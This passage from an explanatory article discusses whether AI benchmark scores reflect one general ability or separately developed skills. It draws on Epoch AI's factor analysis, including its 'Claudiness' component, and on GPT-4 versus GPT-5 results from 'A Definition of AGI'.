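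Computing power and training data could also produce a common factor. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor correlated 0.54 with the number of parameters in a model. Most language models learn from similar collections of text, and many are modified copies of one another. A common factor with these causes is still real. If more computing power improves a model at many unrelated tasks without separate work on each, the training method is general in an important sense.

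Epoch AI contrasts two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs many tasks, so raising it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want all of them. Similarly, expensive cars tend to have better brakes, seats and engines than cheap ones, though better seats don't improve the brakes.

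Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent world in the second component of its data. Models score highly on this component if they are good at using computers and doing office tasks but weaker at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". It probably reflects Anthropic's decision to concentrate on programming and similar work. But the component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI doesn't regard it as strong evidence.

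The choice of benchmarks matters too. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories, such as mathematics and programming. The difference is small, but mathematics and programming are much closer to each other than either is to making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Epoch AI suggests trying a benchmark that measures something unusual, but researchers outside the companies can't easily tell what would be unusual for a model without knowing its training data. A more direct test would be to train a model on one skill and see which others improve, as in the experiment with mice.

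### Strong factors and uneven models

Test scores can share a strong common factor even when every model is much better at some subjects than others. Suppose three models score 60, 75 and 90 in mathematics, and 2, 3 and 4 at storing new memories. The two sets of scores have a correlation of 1, although every model is far worse at memory. Factor analysis doesn't detect this unevenness because it first rescales each test to an average of zero, which removes any difference between a model's strong and weak subjects.

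*A Definition of AGI* scores GPT-4 and GPT-5 in ten domains. GPT-5 scored higher in seven, as one would expect if a single ability had improved, but the scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed didn't change. Two models are too few for a firm conclusion, and small improvements might not show up in such coarse scores. Still, the result counts against the strictest version of Epoch AI's deep world, in which a better model is better at everything. Most of the benchmarks behind the common factors test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or programming, so they would largely miss the three domains where scores didn't change.
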